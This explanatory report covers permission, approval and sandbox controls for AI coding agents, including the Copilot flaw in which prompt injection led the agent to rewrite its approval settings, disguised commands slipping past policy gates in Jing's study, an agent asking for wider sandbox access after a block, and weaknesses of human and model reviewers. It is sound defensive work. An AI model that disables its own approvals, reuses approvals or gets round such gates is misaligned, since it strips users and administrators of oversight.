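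An instructions file is harder to classify. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and it might include an instruction never to touch the payroll folder. According to Anthropic, such instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. The file is therefore data, and Anthropic treats it that way even when an administrator sends it to employees' computers. In an interactive session, employees must approve any hooks that arrive from Anthropic's servers but no longer have to approve instruction text.

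The answer changes if a model approves commands in the user's place and reads the same instructions. The file is then configuration, because its text influences what the system permits.

Suppose a user tells an agent that it can always run the project's tests. If the agent saves this in its memory, the model will have that note next week, but Claude Code will still prompt the user before running the tests if its rules require it. If the user instead grants the same permission by choosing "don't ask again", Claude Code stops prompting, because that choice is saved as configuration.

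Memory can still be dangerous. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in a saved memory, an instructions file or a scheduled agent's stored state will load again at every start. The instruction gives the agent no new permissions, but it can make the agent misuse its existing ones in session after session. Making the memory read-only would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from remembering anything. Anthropic instead expects that products will need to inspect such material when a session begins.

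### The 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the agent in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant for editors such as Visual Studio and VS Code, could write to the file that controlled approvals. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) recounts that a prompt injection could therefore lead the agent to turn off the approvals meant to limit its later actions.

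Microsoft published the flaw on 12 August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773, its number in the CVE public catalogue of security flaws. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* links this number to the project's settings file. In its entry, CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and warns that an attacker could run code on the user's computer. A US government assessment added the next day found no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaw, but rated its possible technical impact as total. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12.

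Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) describes a change to VS Code, released in September, that requires its agent to ask the user before editing certain files. By default, these are files in common system folders, files outside the project, and files whose names begin with a dot, which programs often use for settings.

Microsoft also changed the VS Code setting that approves every action. Users had been turning it on without much thought, some because they wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. Microsoft added what it called a "deservedly scary-looking warning" and renamed the setting without carrying over the old values, so everyone who had turned it on had to do so again.

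Microsoft says that the confirmation for sensitive files does not guarantee protection against changes made by terminal commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it. An AI system can reach a settings file by several routes, and a check in the editing tool covers only one of them.

### Read-only folders inside a writable project

Codex relies on the operating system to block such changes. In its default workspace-write mode, commands can write to most of the project, but the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the protection covers everything inside them. If a project has only a small file pointing to Git data stored elsewhere, Codex protects both the file and the location it points to. `.codex` holds Codex's own settings for the project, and `.git` can hold commands that run when the user saves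 a version.

Committing changes also writes to `.git`, so this protection interferes with ordinary work. An agent that has finished a task may need approval to commit its work.

The newer permission profiles let users write their own file rules, so they can remove the protection by accident. If a profile builds on the standard one for project work, `.codex` stays read-only unless the user explicitly overrides this. OpenAI recommends building on a standard profile for that reason. Its example also sets read-only access for `.devcontainer`, a folder that commonly describes the container a project should run in.

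Claude Code has protected paths too, including `.git` and `.claude`. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves writes to them, except in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, and in planning sessions where bypass mode is available. So a user who turns on bypass mode to avoid prompts about routine edits also stops being asked about settings changes. The sandbox has a firmer rule, which bans commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files.

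Willison points out that agents on the same machine may be able to edit each other's settings even if each is locked out of its own.

### Settings that arrive with a project

A stranger may have already written a harmful setting, which takes effect when the agent reads it. Programming projects often include settings so that everyone on a team has the same rules, and anyone who downloads the project gets them too. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but it used to ask too late to prevent harm from these settings.

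*CVE-2025-59536* (CVE Program, 2025) describes one such flaw, in which code from a project could run before the user accepted the trust question. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. *GHSA-5hhx-v7f6-x7gv* (GitHub, November 2025) describes another, involving the configuration of the package manager Yarn.

The common fix was to delay loading project settings until the user had answered a prompt. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet, even if they seem local.

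Claude Code now immediately applies project rules that forbid an action or require it to ask first. A restriction written by a stranger can be a nuisance, but it cannot give the agent more access. Rules that allow an action, and most of the project's environment variables, take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Codex may similarly run in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

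A single decision to trust a folder, though, covers everything in it, including later changes. In VS Code, once the user has trusted a project, the MCP servers it configures can start without another prompt. Someone who trusted the folder in March could therefore run a server command that a colleague added in June without having seen it. Microsoft advises users to review other people's changes to these configuration files, but users have to remember to do so.

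### Which setting takes precedence

When several files set the same value, the program needs an order of precedence. Claude Code uses the highest of these levels that sets the value:

1. Managed settings, which an organisation's administrator controls.
2. Settings given on the command line, which last for one session.
3. The user's own settings for the project.
4. The project's shared settings, which usually arrive with its files.
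5. The user's settings for all projects.

The project's shared settings take precedence over the user's general ones. If a user wants to approve every file edit but a team's project is set to accept edits without asking, sessions in that project will start with the team's choice unless the user overrides it at level 2 or 3. This is convenient for teams, but it would be alarming if it applied to every setting, since the project may come from a stranger on the internet.

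Anthropic therefore blocks the riskiest values in project files. These files cannot start a session in bypass mode or in the automatic mode where a model approves commands, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Until version 2.1.257, they could select bypass mode.

Lists work differently from single values. Claude Code combines the lists of allowed actions from all levels, so a user can add permissions that the administrator's list doesn't include. To prevent this, an administrator has to turn on another setting that makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's permission rules. For a few security settings, Claude Code uses the strictest value from any level, even if the administrator chose a looser one.

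The strictest value for a setting is not always obvious. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that if Claude Code cannot read an administrator's value for certain restrictions, it assumes the most restrictive value until someone corrects the mistake. The setting that turns off all hooks is an exception. Turning off all hooks would disable the ones an administrator had installed to check what the agent does, even though it sounds cautious.

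### Settings fixed by an administrator

An agent running under a user's account can usually change whatever the user can change. If an administrator keeps the settings in a system folder that ordinary accounts cannot write to, neither the agent nor the user can loosen them.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements from managed defaults. Users can change a default during a session, but Codex restores it at the next start. They cannot override a requirement. If a user's setting conflicts with one, Codex switches to a permitted value and tells the user. For example, an administrator can rule out full-access mode by permitting only the read-only and workspace-write modes. Administrators can also require command rules that forbid a command or make Codex ask first, but not rules that approve one.

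In June 2026, GitHub added a narrower control to Copilot that lets administrators stop users from switching approvals off, both in VS Code and in Copilot's command-line program. The February release of VS Code had let users turn automatic approval of everything on or off with one chat command, a feature GitHub (2026) suggested combining with a sandbox for terminal commands. Copilot automatically fetches the administrators' rule for everyone with a licence through the company's enterprise account, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*.

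The rule is a line in a file that the company keeps in a repository (a shared project store) on GitHub. Anyone who can edit that file can presumably change the policy for the whole company, so the protection depends on controlling who can edit it. Anthropic likewise lets only an organisation's owners change its server-managed settings, so the owners' accounts need strong authentication. Anthropic's audit log can record who made a change, from which device, and the old and new values.

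These controls restrain an agent or a careless user better than a determined user. A developer with administrator rights on their own laptop can edit the managed file, although the company's software can restore it on a schedule. Settings that Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's servers are even easier to avoid. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and says that a user on an unmanaged device can bypass them without administrator rights. Mistral's *Admin config* describes the version for Mistral's programming agent as "a distribution mechanism, not a security control".

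An administrator's settings cannot restrict an agent until they load. If Codex cannot fetch its requirements from OpenAI and has no valid saved copy, it runs without them, though any requirements stored on the computer still apply. Claude Code normally does much the same, and on some first starts its rules load after a short delay. Mistral's agent uses the user's own settings if it cannot apply the administrator's. None of these behaviors is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's terms.

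Anthropic offers a stricter option that makes Claude Code exit if it cannot fetch the current settings at startup. Administrators can install this option on the computer itself, so that it works before the first successful fetch. But users covered by it cannot start Claude Code when Anthropic's server is unreachable. Anthropic can also require that some organisations' settings be in place before a session starts.

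A managed setting also applies only to the product that reads it. Claude Code's rules don't restrict a developer who uses the same model through another tool. VS Code can run Claude and Codex as well as Copilot, but Claude and Codex can't enforce Copilot's managed controls, so VS Code disables both when those controls apply. If an administrator makes an exception, both run without the Copilot restrictions.

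### What this costs people who change settings often

In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes being in the middle of a software release when Claude Code asked, for the fourteenth time, whether it could run a command that reads logs. The developer had already approved the command several times in that session. Each time, the developer had to read the command, decide whether it was safe, approve it and then find their place in the release again. *Stop asking me* recommends broad access to shell commands for experienced developers.

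This is only one developer's story, but it shows how a protection can annoy users into turning it off. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently rather than giving up supervision.

VS Code's confirmation prompts are most burdensome for people who work mainly on configuration. Someone who maintains start-up files and deployment settings all day will see a prompt for many of their edits, while a colleague writing ordinary code may rarely see one. Users can choose which files need confirmation, and the obvious way to see fewer prompts is to exempt the files they edit most. For someone who works on configuration, these are the files that most need protection.

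With administrator controls, users wait for someone else to act instead of answering the same permission prompt repeatedly. These controls can also have effects the administrator didn't intend. If a company sets Claude Code to accept only managed permission rules, that setting also discards the rules that give Claude Cowork access to the folders a user has connected. In sessions that require approval before edits, Cowork cannot show the approval prompt, so Claude cannot save files in those folders. To restore access, the administrator has to add a rule for the folders, and the user then has to start a new session.

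Temporary changes are a reasonable compromise for some of this work. A user can start Claude Code with different settings for one session, within the administrator's limits, without changing the saved files. Codex's managed defaults similarly return at the next start. A forgotten change then lasts for hours instead of months. But a hijacked agent may need only a few minutes without approvals, so a company would still want to make its most important restrictions permanent.

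## Administrative paths that require several factors and human approval

Even permanent restrictions sometimes have to change, such as when a team adopts a new code library or an administrator leaves. An administrative path is a route for changing settings, permissions or security rules. If an agent can use that route freely, it can remove every restriction the route controls. Companies protected such paths long before AI agents existed, usually by requiring people to prove their identity again before a sensitive change or a second person to approve it.

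### Authentication factors and step-up

According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), an authentication factor is something you know (such as a password), something you have (such as a hardware key) or something you are (such as a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires factors of at least two different types. A password and the answer to a security question don't qualify, because both are things you know. A hardware key that works only after it has read the owner's fingerprint provides two factors by itself.

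Using different types of factor helps because they rarely fail together. A remote attacker may guess a password but cannot easily take a security key from the owner's desk.

Step-up authentication is a demand for fresh or stronger proof of identity before one sensitive action. For example, an online shop could let customers browse all week on one login but ask for a second factor before an expensive order. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, set out a standard way to do this. It extends OAuth, a system in which apps use tokens instead of passwords to act for a user:

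1. The app sends a request with the token it already has.
2. The service refuses, and specifies the kind of login it wants, how recent the login must be, or both.
3. The app sends the user to a separate login server, where the user logs in as required.
4. The login server issues a new token that records how and when the user logged in.
5. The app repeats the request with the new token, and the service checks it.

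Renewing a token does not change the recorded login time, so an app cannot make an old login look fresh. The standard lets each service decide which requests need the extra step. A mail service might accept the morning's login for silencing notifications, but require a login within the last minute before it forwards all mail to a new address. The service would refuse an agent that tried to turn on forwarding, and only the user could complete the login.

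### What a second factor proves

Touching a hardware key or entering a code from a phone shows that a person with access to the device has responded. That person is probably the owner, unless the owner has lost the device. This is useful against a hijacked agent, which can send any text but cannot press a button on a physical key.

NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for a process that requires the person to respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to stop malicious software from using a connected key without the owner's knowledge. A face scan does not always show intent, because the camera may capture the owner's face while they are using the phone for something else.

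However, this shows only that the person intends to log in, not that they have read the proposed change, understand it or want it. Suppose an agent asks a user to touch their key to "finish updating your settings", and the update turns on mail forwarding to a stranger. The service receives valid proof that the right person was present, even though the user didn't know what they were approving. The employee who pasted a researcher's harmful prompt into Claude Code in February 2026 might well have touched a key too.

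NIST also lists authentication fatigue as a threat, in which an attacker sends repeated login requests until the user approves one to make them stop. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked action could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

### Keeping the factor out of the agent's reach

A second factor adds nothing if the agent can supply it. This can happen in several ordinary ways:

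- The user keeps a password in a file the agent can read.
- An app on the same computer generates the codes, and the agent can see the screen.
- The service sends codes by email, and the agent reads the user's mail.
- The user types a code into the chat because the agent asked for it.

NIST does not count codes that people type by hand as resistant to phishing, because nothing ties a code to a particular login and whoever receives it can pass it on. Some hardware keys avoid this by using the website's name when they calculate a response, so a response meant for a fake site is useless on the real one. This ties the response to a site but not to a particular change on that site.

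An open login session causes a bigger problem. After a login, the service gives the browser a secret, usually in a cookie, and treats every request that carries the secret as the user's. Requests from an agent working in the user's own browser carry the same cookie, so the agent never needs the key the user logged in with, however strong that key is. NIST forbids services from treating an app's access token as a sign that the user is present, since the token may stay valid long after the user has left.

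Session time limits offer only partial protection. For two-factor logins, NIST recommends ending a session after at most 24 hours, or after an hour without activity. But activity resets the one-hour limit, and a service may be unable to tell an agent's clicks from the user's. An agent that clicks every few minutes could therefore keep a session open all night after the user has gone home.

Asking for the second factor before every action would close this gap, but NIST warns that constant requests encourage workarounds such as storing the secret that unlocks a key. A stored secret could put the factor back within the agent's reach, which is a good reason to reserve step-up authentication for a few sensitive actions.

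### Temporary rights and protected deletions

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets administrators go without administrator rights until they need them. An administrator activates a role for one to 24 hours, after which the rights expire. An organization can require a second factor, a written reason or someone's approval before activation. It can also require a support ticket number, but Microsoft does not check that number against any ticketing system.

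If an administrator has a role for only the one hour a week they need it, a hijacked agent can misuse the role only during that hour. The agent may still be able to do everything the role permits in that time.

Microsoft says its system might not require a second factor when a user activates a role if the user already gave one earlier in the session. If the role needed no approval, an agent in that session could presumably activate it alone. Companies can require a login method at activation that differs from the one used to sign in, but once the user has completed it, the system may not require it again for later activations in that session. Anyone who can edit the access policies can remove the requirement, so Microsoft advises companies to protect those people's accounts as highly privileged.

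Amazon's S3 storage service, which can keep old versions of a file when somebody overwrites or deletes it, offers a narrower control. Amazon's *Configuring MFA delete* describes an option that requires a code from a device to permanently delete a version or to change whether S3 keeps versions. The option covers the versioning setting because an attacker who turned versioning off could destroy later data by overwriting it.

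An agent with ordinary permission to write files can therefore keep working without any prompts, and if it ruins a file, the earlier version survives. But old versions accumulate until the owner removes them, because S3 cannot combine this option with rules that automatically delete old files. According to AWS's *Deleting an object from an MFA delete-enabled bucket*, only the root user, who has full control of the account, can remove them. Requiring that login for routine cleanup fits poorly with least privilege.

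### Approval by two people

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege requires two keys to open one lock. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a modern version, in which a company names a team of approvers and sets how many must agree. A request expires after 24 hours, and silence counts as a refusal. If enough approvers agree, AWS automatically runs the approved operation, so the requester can't substitute another. Changing the team also requires the team's approval, so an administrator can't replace a careful approver with a compliant one without the team's consent.

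AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only a few operations that can use this approval, such as restoring access to a locked backup vault and importing the certificate that other encryption keys depend on. AWS advises against using it for operations that must happen immediately.

Until February 2026, administrators who managed a company's logins could bypass the approvers by resetting an approver's credentials and voting as that person. AWS now emails approvers a six-digit code when they vote, and they have ten minutes and three attempts to enter it (AWS, 2026). This stops the administrator, but the protection now depends partly on who can read the approver's email, which may include an email agent.

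Microsoft's system settles a request as soon as one approver answers, and Microsoft's *Lab 26* notes that companies cannot require two approvals. A single approval involves two people when one person makes the request and another approves it, but only one when an agent makes the request from a user's account and the same user approves it.

Many projects require someone other than the author to approve a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when Copilot writes a change and asks a user to review it, that user's approval does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it.

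GitHub has since made some of its human checks optional. By default, automated workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until a person approves them, because the workflows can have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets a project's administrators skip this step to get test results sooner. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) goes further, describing a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's own approval towards the required number. If an administrator turns it on in a project that requires one approval, a developer's change could be merged without a second person having read it.

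Replacing the second person with a model weakens the rule. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents can get around separation of duties by routing approvals through each other. Two copies of the same model are also likely to make similar mistakes, so one may not catch the other's.

### Approving one exact action

These gates differ in how much a single approval permits.

| Gate | What one approval covers | When it ends |
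|---|---|---|
| Temporary role (Microsoft) | Everything the role permits | After 1 to 24 hours |
| OAuth step-up | Any request the new token permits | When the token expires or the service considers the login too old |
| Multi-party approval (AWS) | One requested operation | When the operation runs |
| MFA delete (AWS) | One deletion or change to versioning | With that request |
| Copilot's approval of a code change | The change as Copilot reviewed it | When someone adds to the change |
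| Jing's policy gate | The exact bytes of one file | After one use |

A broad approval can let an agent change an action after the user has approved it. For example, a user may approve a script that tidies a folder, after which the agent edits the script and runs the new version under the old approval. MFA delete partly shares this problem. Each request names the version to delete, but the device generates its code independently of that version, so a user who reads the code out to an agent is trusting the agent to attach it to the right request.

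Jing's study from September 2026 tested a stricter arrangement, in which four parts share the work:

1. A planner drafts a structured request, which names an operation from a fixed list and the exact files it affects.
2. A policy gate applies 17 fixed rules and decides whether to allow the request, refuse it or ask a person. If nobody answers, the gate refuses. It also records a digest, a short value calculated from the file that will run.
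3. An executor recalculates the digest just before running the file. If even one byte has changed, the digests differ and the file does not run. The executor also marks the approval as used.
4. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule but does not approve anything.

Jing added two of these protections only after tests exposed flaws that design reviews had missed. The first version checked the description of the request but not the file itself, and two of seven altered files ran and deleted a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven ran. An earlier version also blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid only once raised this to 100%.

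The benchmark's 313 cases include legitimate work and deliberate faults as well as attacks. The attack success rates in the study come from 117 dangerous commands disguised to get past the rules:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four parts | 30.8% |
| All four parts and a sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox therefore accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. Checking the file's bytes made no difference to these attacks, because the commands were dangerous from the start. In 31 cases where changes were made after approval, the check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

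Jing also tried the easier alternative of telling a model to require approval before any dangerous action. Three models from different companies let through 89.8% to 100% of a sample of 59 disguised attacks. This supports putting the gate outside the model, although the samples were not identical.

The 11.1% rate of wrongly refused legitimate actions comes from only six of 54 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The sandbox caused all six refusals, and the policy gate on its own caused none. According to Jing, the refusals happened because the gate approved work in the temporary folder while the sandbox allowed writing only in the working folder. Developers could probably avoid some of them by making the gate and the sandbox allow the same folders.

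The study has several other limits. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. The simulation predicted that five of the attacks Jing then ran for real would succeed. Five did, but they were a different five. Only one of the successful attacks, a deletion on another disk, truly escaped the sandbox. Jing used a single Windows computer and did not test agents that work together to defeat the gate.

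The study also does not measure how well people judge requests, because no person took part in the approvals. Jing assumed that every request the gate would have sent to a person was approved. This assumption is cautious for measuring attacks and fairly close to how people behave.

### When people stop reading

The main criticism of human approval is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from about 93% earlier.

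Anthropic also ran an experiment that put a dangerous command among the prompts shown to each of 1,053 testers. Hyrax, a site for developers, reports that 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline suggests that fatigue contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers missed the command even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may have cared less than they would have about their own files. Anthropic published the results while announcing a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even allowing for some bias, an approval step that stops one dangerous command in seven is weak.

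If two approvers each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they catch only about 25% (1 − 0.864²). The real figure may be lower because each may assume that the other has checked.

One response is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The remaining prompts matter more, because many concern attempts to leave the sandbox.

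Hyrax points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual prompts, and infers that they read the plans carefully. This is plausible, but people may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the figures show that users engage with plans but not necessarily that they notice danger in them. None of these measurements comes from an administrative gate that someone sees once a month and opens with a hardware key. People may well read more carefully there, but the early-session result is a reason not to assume so.

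### Automatic reviewers

Another response is to have a model review the requests. Codex's optional auto-review examines only actions that already need approval. It looks for data leaks, attempts to find credentials, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. According to OpenAI, the reviewer can approve a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it. It always refuses actions at the highest risk level. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action does not run.

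Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still have to turn it on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

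A reviewing model also makes mistakes. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that auto mode missed about 17% of 52 actions in which Claude overstepped its task. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

An independent test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not, such as cleaning up old branches without specifying which ones. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked about 20% of the harmless ones. This was partly because some file edits never went to the reviewer, but the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did receive. The paper tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks chosen to be difficult, so the error rates are probably much lower in everyday work.

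The two tests are compatible. A model can recognise a plainly dangerous command more reliably than a tired person can, but when a request is unclear, only the user knows which branches they wanted to keep. In a statement quoted by Resilient Cyber, Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high ...".

### Sandboxes with and without exceptions

A person or model can approve a request to leave Claude Code's sandbox, so the sandbox is only as strong as that reviewer's judgement. The first version of Claude Cowork had no component that could grant such an exception.

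By default, OpenAI's Codex asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox. If the user turns approval prompts off and keeps the sandbox on, forbidden actions fail, and Codex does what it can within the limits. Users can also set Codex to ask about some kinds of request and automatically reject others. For example, a company could let Codex ask before it uses a connected app but reject every request to leave the sandbox.

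Jing observed an agent running unsupervised in a sandbox. After the sandbox blocked an operation, the agent asked for wider access on its own initiative. Nobody was there to grant it, so the request failed and the target file stayed unchanged. Jing did not measure what happens when a person is available to answer, and notes that people can be persuaded.

Some legitimate tasks fail in a sandbox without exceptions, and the user then has to change the configuration and start again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. A user who has spent an afternoon on this may remove the sandbox altogether, which is worse than granting one exception.

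Such a sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it. Anthropic later moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some had to reach other programs on the computer, such as databases. Administrators now decide which of these servers to allow, and the allowed servers run without the virtual machine's restrictions.

People therefore still make exceptions, but they do so while setting up the system. The agent has not yet read any text from strangers, so a prompt injection cannot have shaped the request, and the person deciding is not in the middle of another task.

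## Plain text inputs and queues with limited permissions

Once an agent starts work, it reads text from strangers, and nobody can approve every sentence first. Most programs can handle such text more safely than a language model can, because the text a model reads also determines what it does next. A word processor, for example, displays a threatening letter and a shopping list in the same way, and neither can make it delete a file.

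### Why text can act as a command

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by title. If a careless programmer built the search command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor could type part of a database command and make the database run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language databases use for commands.

A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents this. The website first sends the command with a gap where the title belongs, which sets the operation the database will perform. The visitor's text arrives separately and can only fill the gap. If someone types "delete all loans", the database looks for a book with that title. This works however the visitor phrases the text, because it doesn't rely on spotting suspicious words.

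A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and predicts the next token from all of them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that many security professionals miss this difference, and thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

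Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore commands between them. This makes attacks harder, but the markers are part of the same sequence as the email, and the model has only learned from examples to treat them as boundaries. A visitor's words can change which books the library's database finds, but the database still runs a search. In a model, the calculation that turns an email into a summary also determines whether the model writes a summary at all.

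David C gives the example of a recruiter using a model to score CVs, where a candidate could hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Blocking that sentence would not help much, because there are endless ways to rephrase it. David C therefore recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, enforced outside the model.

For example, the recruiter's system could accept nothing from the model except a score from 1 to 10. The candidate might still get an undeserved 10, but the hidden sentence could not make the system email the other CVs to anyone.

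### Four rights that define a queue

A limited-permission queue applies such limits to text. It is a holding place where people or programs submit items, and a separate program, the processor, takes them out and handles them in set ways. Four rights define it:

- who may submit items
- who may read them
- what form the items must take
- what the processor may do with them

Suppose a school lets parents report absences online. Only parents may submit a notice, and only the school's attendance program may read it. Each notice contains a pupil number, a date and one of five reasons. The program has permission only to mark that pupil absent on that date. Someone who steals a parent's password can report a false absence but cannot change a grade.

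The queue processes true and false notices in the same way. Its safety depends on no notice being able to do much harm. A content filter would instead have to classify each notice as honest or malicious, and would sometimes be wrong.

A sandbox confines running code, but a parent's notice contains no code. A sandbox around the attendance program would have to let the program edit attendance records, and the queue's rules determine which of those edits a notice can cause. Real systems often use all three methods together.

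### Mail servers: anyone may add, nobody may alter

Mail software has used such queues for decades. Every user of a shared computer needs to send mail, so every user must be able to add messages to the outgoing queue. But users must not be able to read, change or delete each other's messages there.

Sendmail, the most popular mail server in the 1990s, ran entirely with superuser privileges. A small mistake anywhere in its 41,000 lines of code could give an attacker control of the computer. Daniel J. Bernstein was tired of its security flaws and wrote a replacement called qmail, which divides the work among small programs that each treat data from the others as untrusted.

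Bernstein, in *The qmail security guarantee*, explains that only one of these programs, qmail-queue, runs with its own permissions regardless of who starts it. All it does is add a new message to the queue. Users can run it, but they cannot access the queue in any other way. Most of the other steps have restricted accounts of their own:

| Program | Task | Account |
|---|---|---|
| qmail-smtpd | Receives mail from the network | qmaild |
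| qmail-queue | Adds messages to the queue | qmailq |
| qmail-send | Decides what to deliver next | qmails |
| qmail-remote | Sends mail to other servers | qmailr |
| qmail-local | Delivers mail to a user on the same computer | The recipient's own account |

Hafiz, Johnson and Afandi (2004), in *The Security Architecture of qmail*, examine what an attacker would gain by taking over qmail-smtpd, the program most exposed to strangers. The program can't write to the queue or to users' files, so at worst the attacker could make it submit bad messages to qmail-queue. Two programs still need superuser powers. One, which starts local deliveries, has fewer than 500 lines of code and writes no files.

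Postfix, another replacement for Sendmail, eventually adopted a similar design. At first, any user could write directly to the directory where local mail waited. According to Postfix's original security overview, users could not read each other's messages there, but they could fill the directory with junk or make the server deliver someone else's message several times. A message to Bugtraq, a security mailing list, described a possible attack that would have stopped mail delivery.

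Wietse Venema, who wrote Postfix, replaced the open directory with a protected one and a small program called postdrop, which has permission to add messages. He had wanted to avoid programs with special permissions but saw no acceptable alternative. "It feels like a defeat", he wrote in *Postfix design directions* (1998). Bernstein had also suggested a protected queue.

Postfix's architecture overview describes how postdrop now places a local user's message in the protected directory, where a program called pickup collects and checks it. Another program adds any missing headers and puts the message in the main queue, from which the queue manager sends it to the right delivery program.

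Postfix also limits the destinations a queue file can specify. Some deliveries are dangerous because they write to a file or run a command, and the queue file format can't record such destinations. The delivery program reads them from the recipient's own settings instead, so an attacker can't request these deliveries by forging a queue file.

Most of Postfix's background programs share one account, whereas qmail gives each step a separate one. Postfix's current documentation says that the shared account, "postfix", must never own the configuration files, because that would be "too convenient" for someone who had taken over one of the programs.

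### Bernstein's objection to his own design

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), Bernstein concludes that qmail's restricted accounts "didn't help at all". He imagines an attacker who takes over qmail-remote. The attacker would have only the permissions of the qmailr account, but all outgoing mail passes through that account, so they could steal or alter every message, which is what users most wanted to prevent. Bernstein instead credits qmail's security record to its small number of bugs. He knew of four and considered none of them a security hole.

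That record ended when the security company Qualys showed that an attacker could use a flaw in qmail to run code. Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Qmail mail transport agent allows RCE* recounts that a researcher had reported this flaw and two others in 2005, but Bernstein thought nobody could exploit them in a standard installation. Bonaccorso (2020), in *netqmail security update*, announced fixes for Debian, a version of Linux, in May 2020.

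So even a very careful programmer can be wrong about which bugs are dangerous, which is a good reason to limit the damage as well. The case for limiting damage is stronger for language models, because nobody knows how to remove the weakness that prompt injection exploits. But Bernstein was right that an account's restrictions don't protect the data the account handles. An agent that reads private mail can leak it, however few other permissions the agent has.

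Bernstein proposed the stricter goal of arranging the system so that a program cannot violate the user's security requirements, whatever it does. He gives the example of code that extracts an address from an email. If the code can read only that email and output only one piece of text, an attacker who takes it over can only choose the address. The email's sender could already do that, so the attacker gains nothing.

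The recruiter's system only partly meets this standard. Allowing the model to output only a score protects the other candidates' CVs, but it does not stop candidates from manipulating their own scores.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows: from bug report to proposed change

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies the idea of a queue to AI agents. A project's maintainers describe a routine job, such as sorting new bug reports, in plain language, and an agent does it on a virtual machine. The system runs on GitHub Actions, an older service for automating projects, where all parts of a job can normally access the same files and credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that this shared access would be dangerous with an agent, which GitHub assumes will try to do things it shouldn't.

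The system therefore splits each workflow into separate jobs with different permissions. The agent can read the project but can't change it. Instead, it produces a staged write, which is a proposed change that a separate part of the system applies after checks.

Suppose a stranger reports that a recipe app crashes when a recipe has no photo, and ends the report with a paragraph in ordinary English telling any AI that reads it to do something else. The app's maintainers let their AI agent post one comment, add labels from a fixed list and open one pull request.

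According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a preliminary job checks whether the person who triggered the workflow has a permitted role. By default, the agent's GitHub tools also show it only material from owners, members and collaborators on public projects. These defaults would protect the recipe app well, but the maintainers have loosened them because most of its bug reports come from strangers.

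Next, a job cleans up the text of the report. It changes mentions of users so that they do not send notifications and replaces links to untrusted sites with "(redacted)". It also converts HTML tags to plain parentheses and cuts text longer than half a megabyte. None of this affects a paragraph of ordinary English, so the injected instructions reach the agent.

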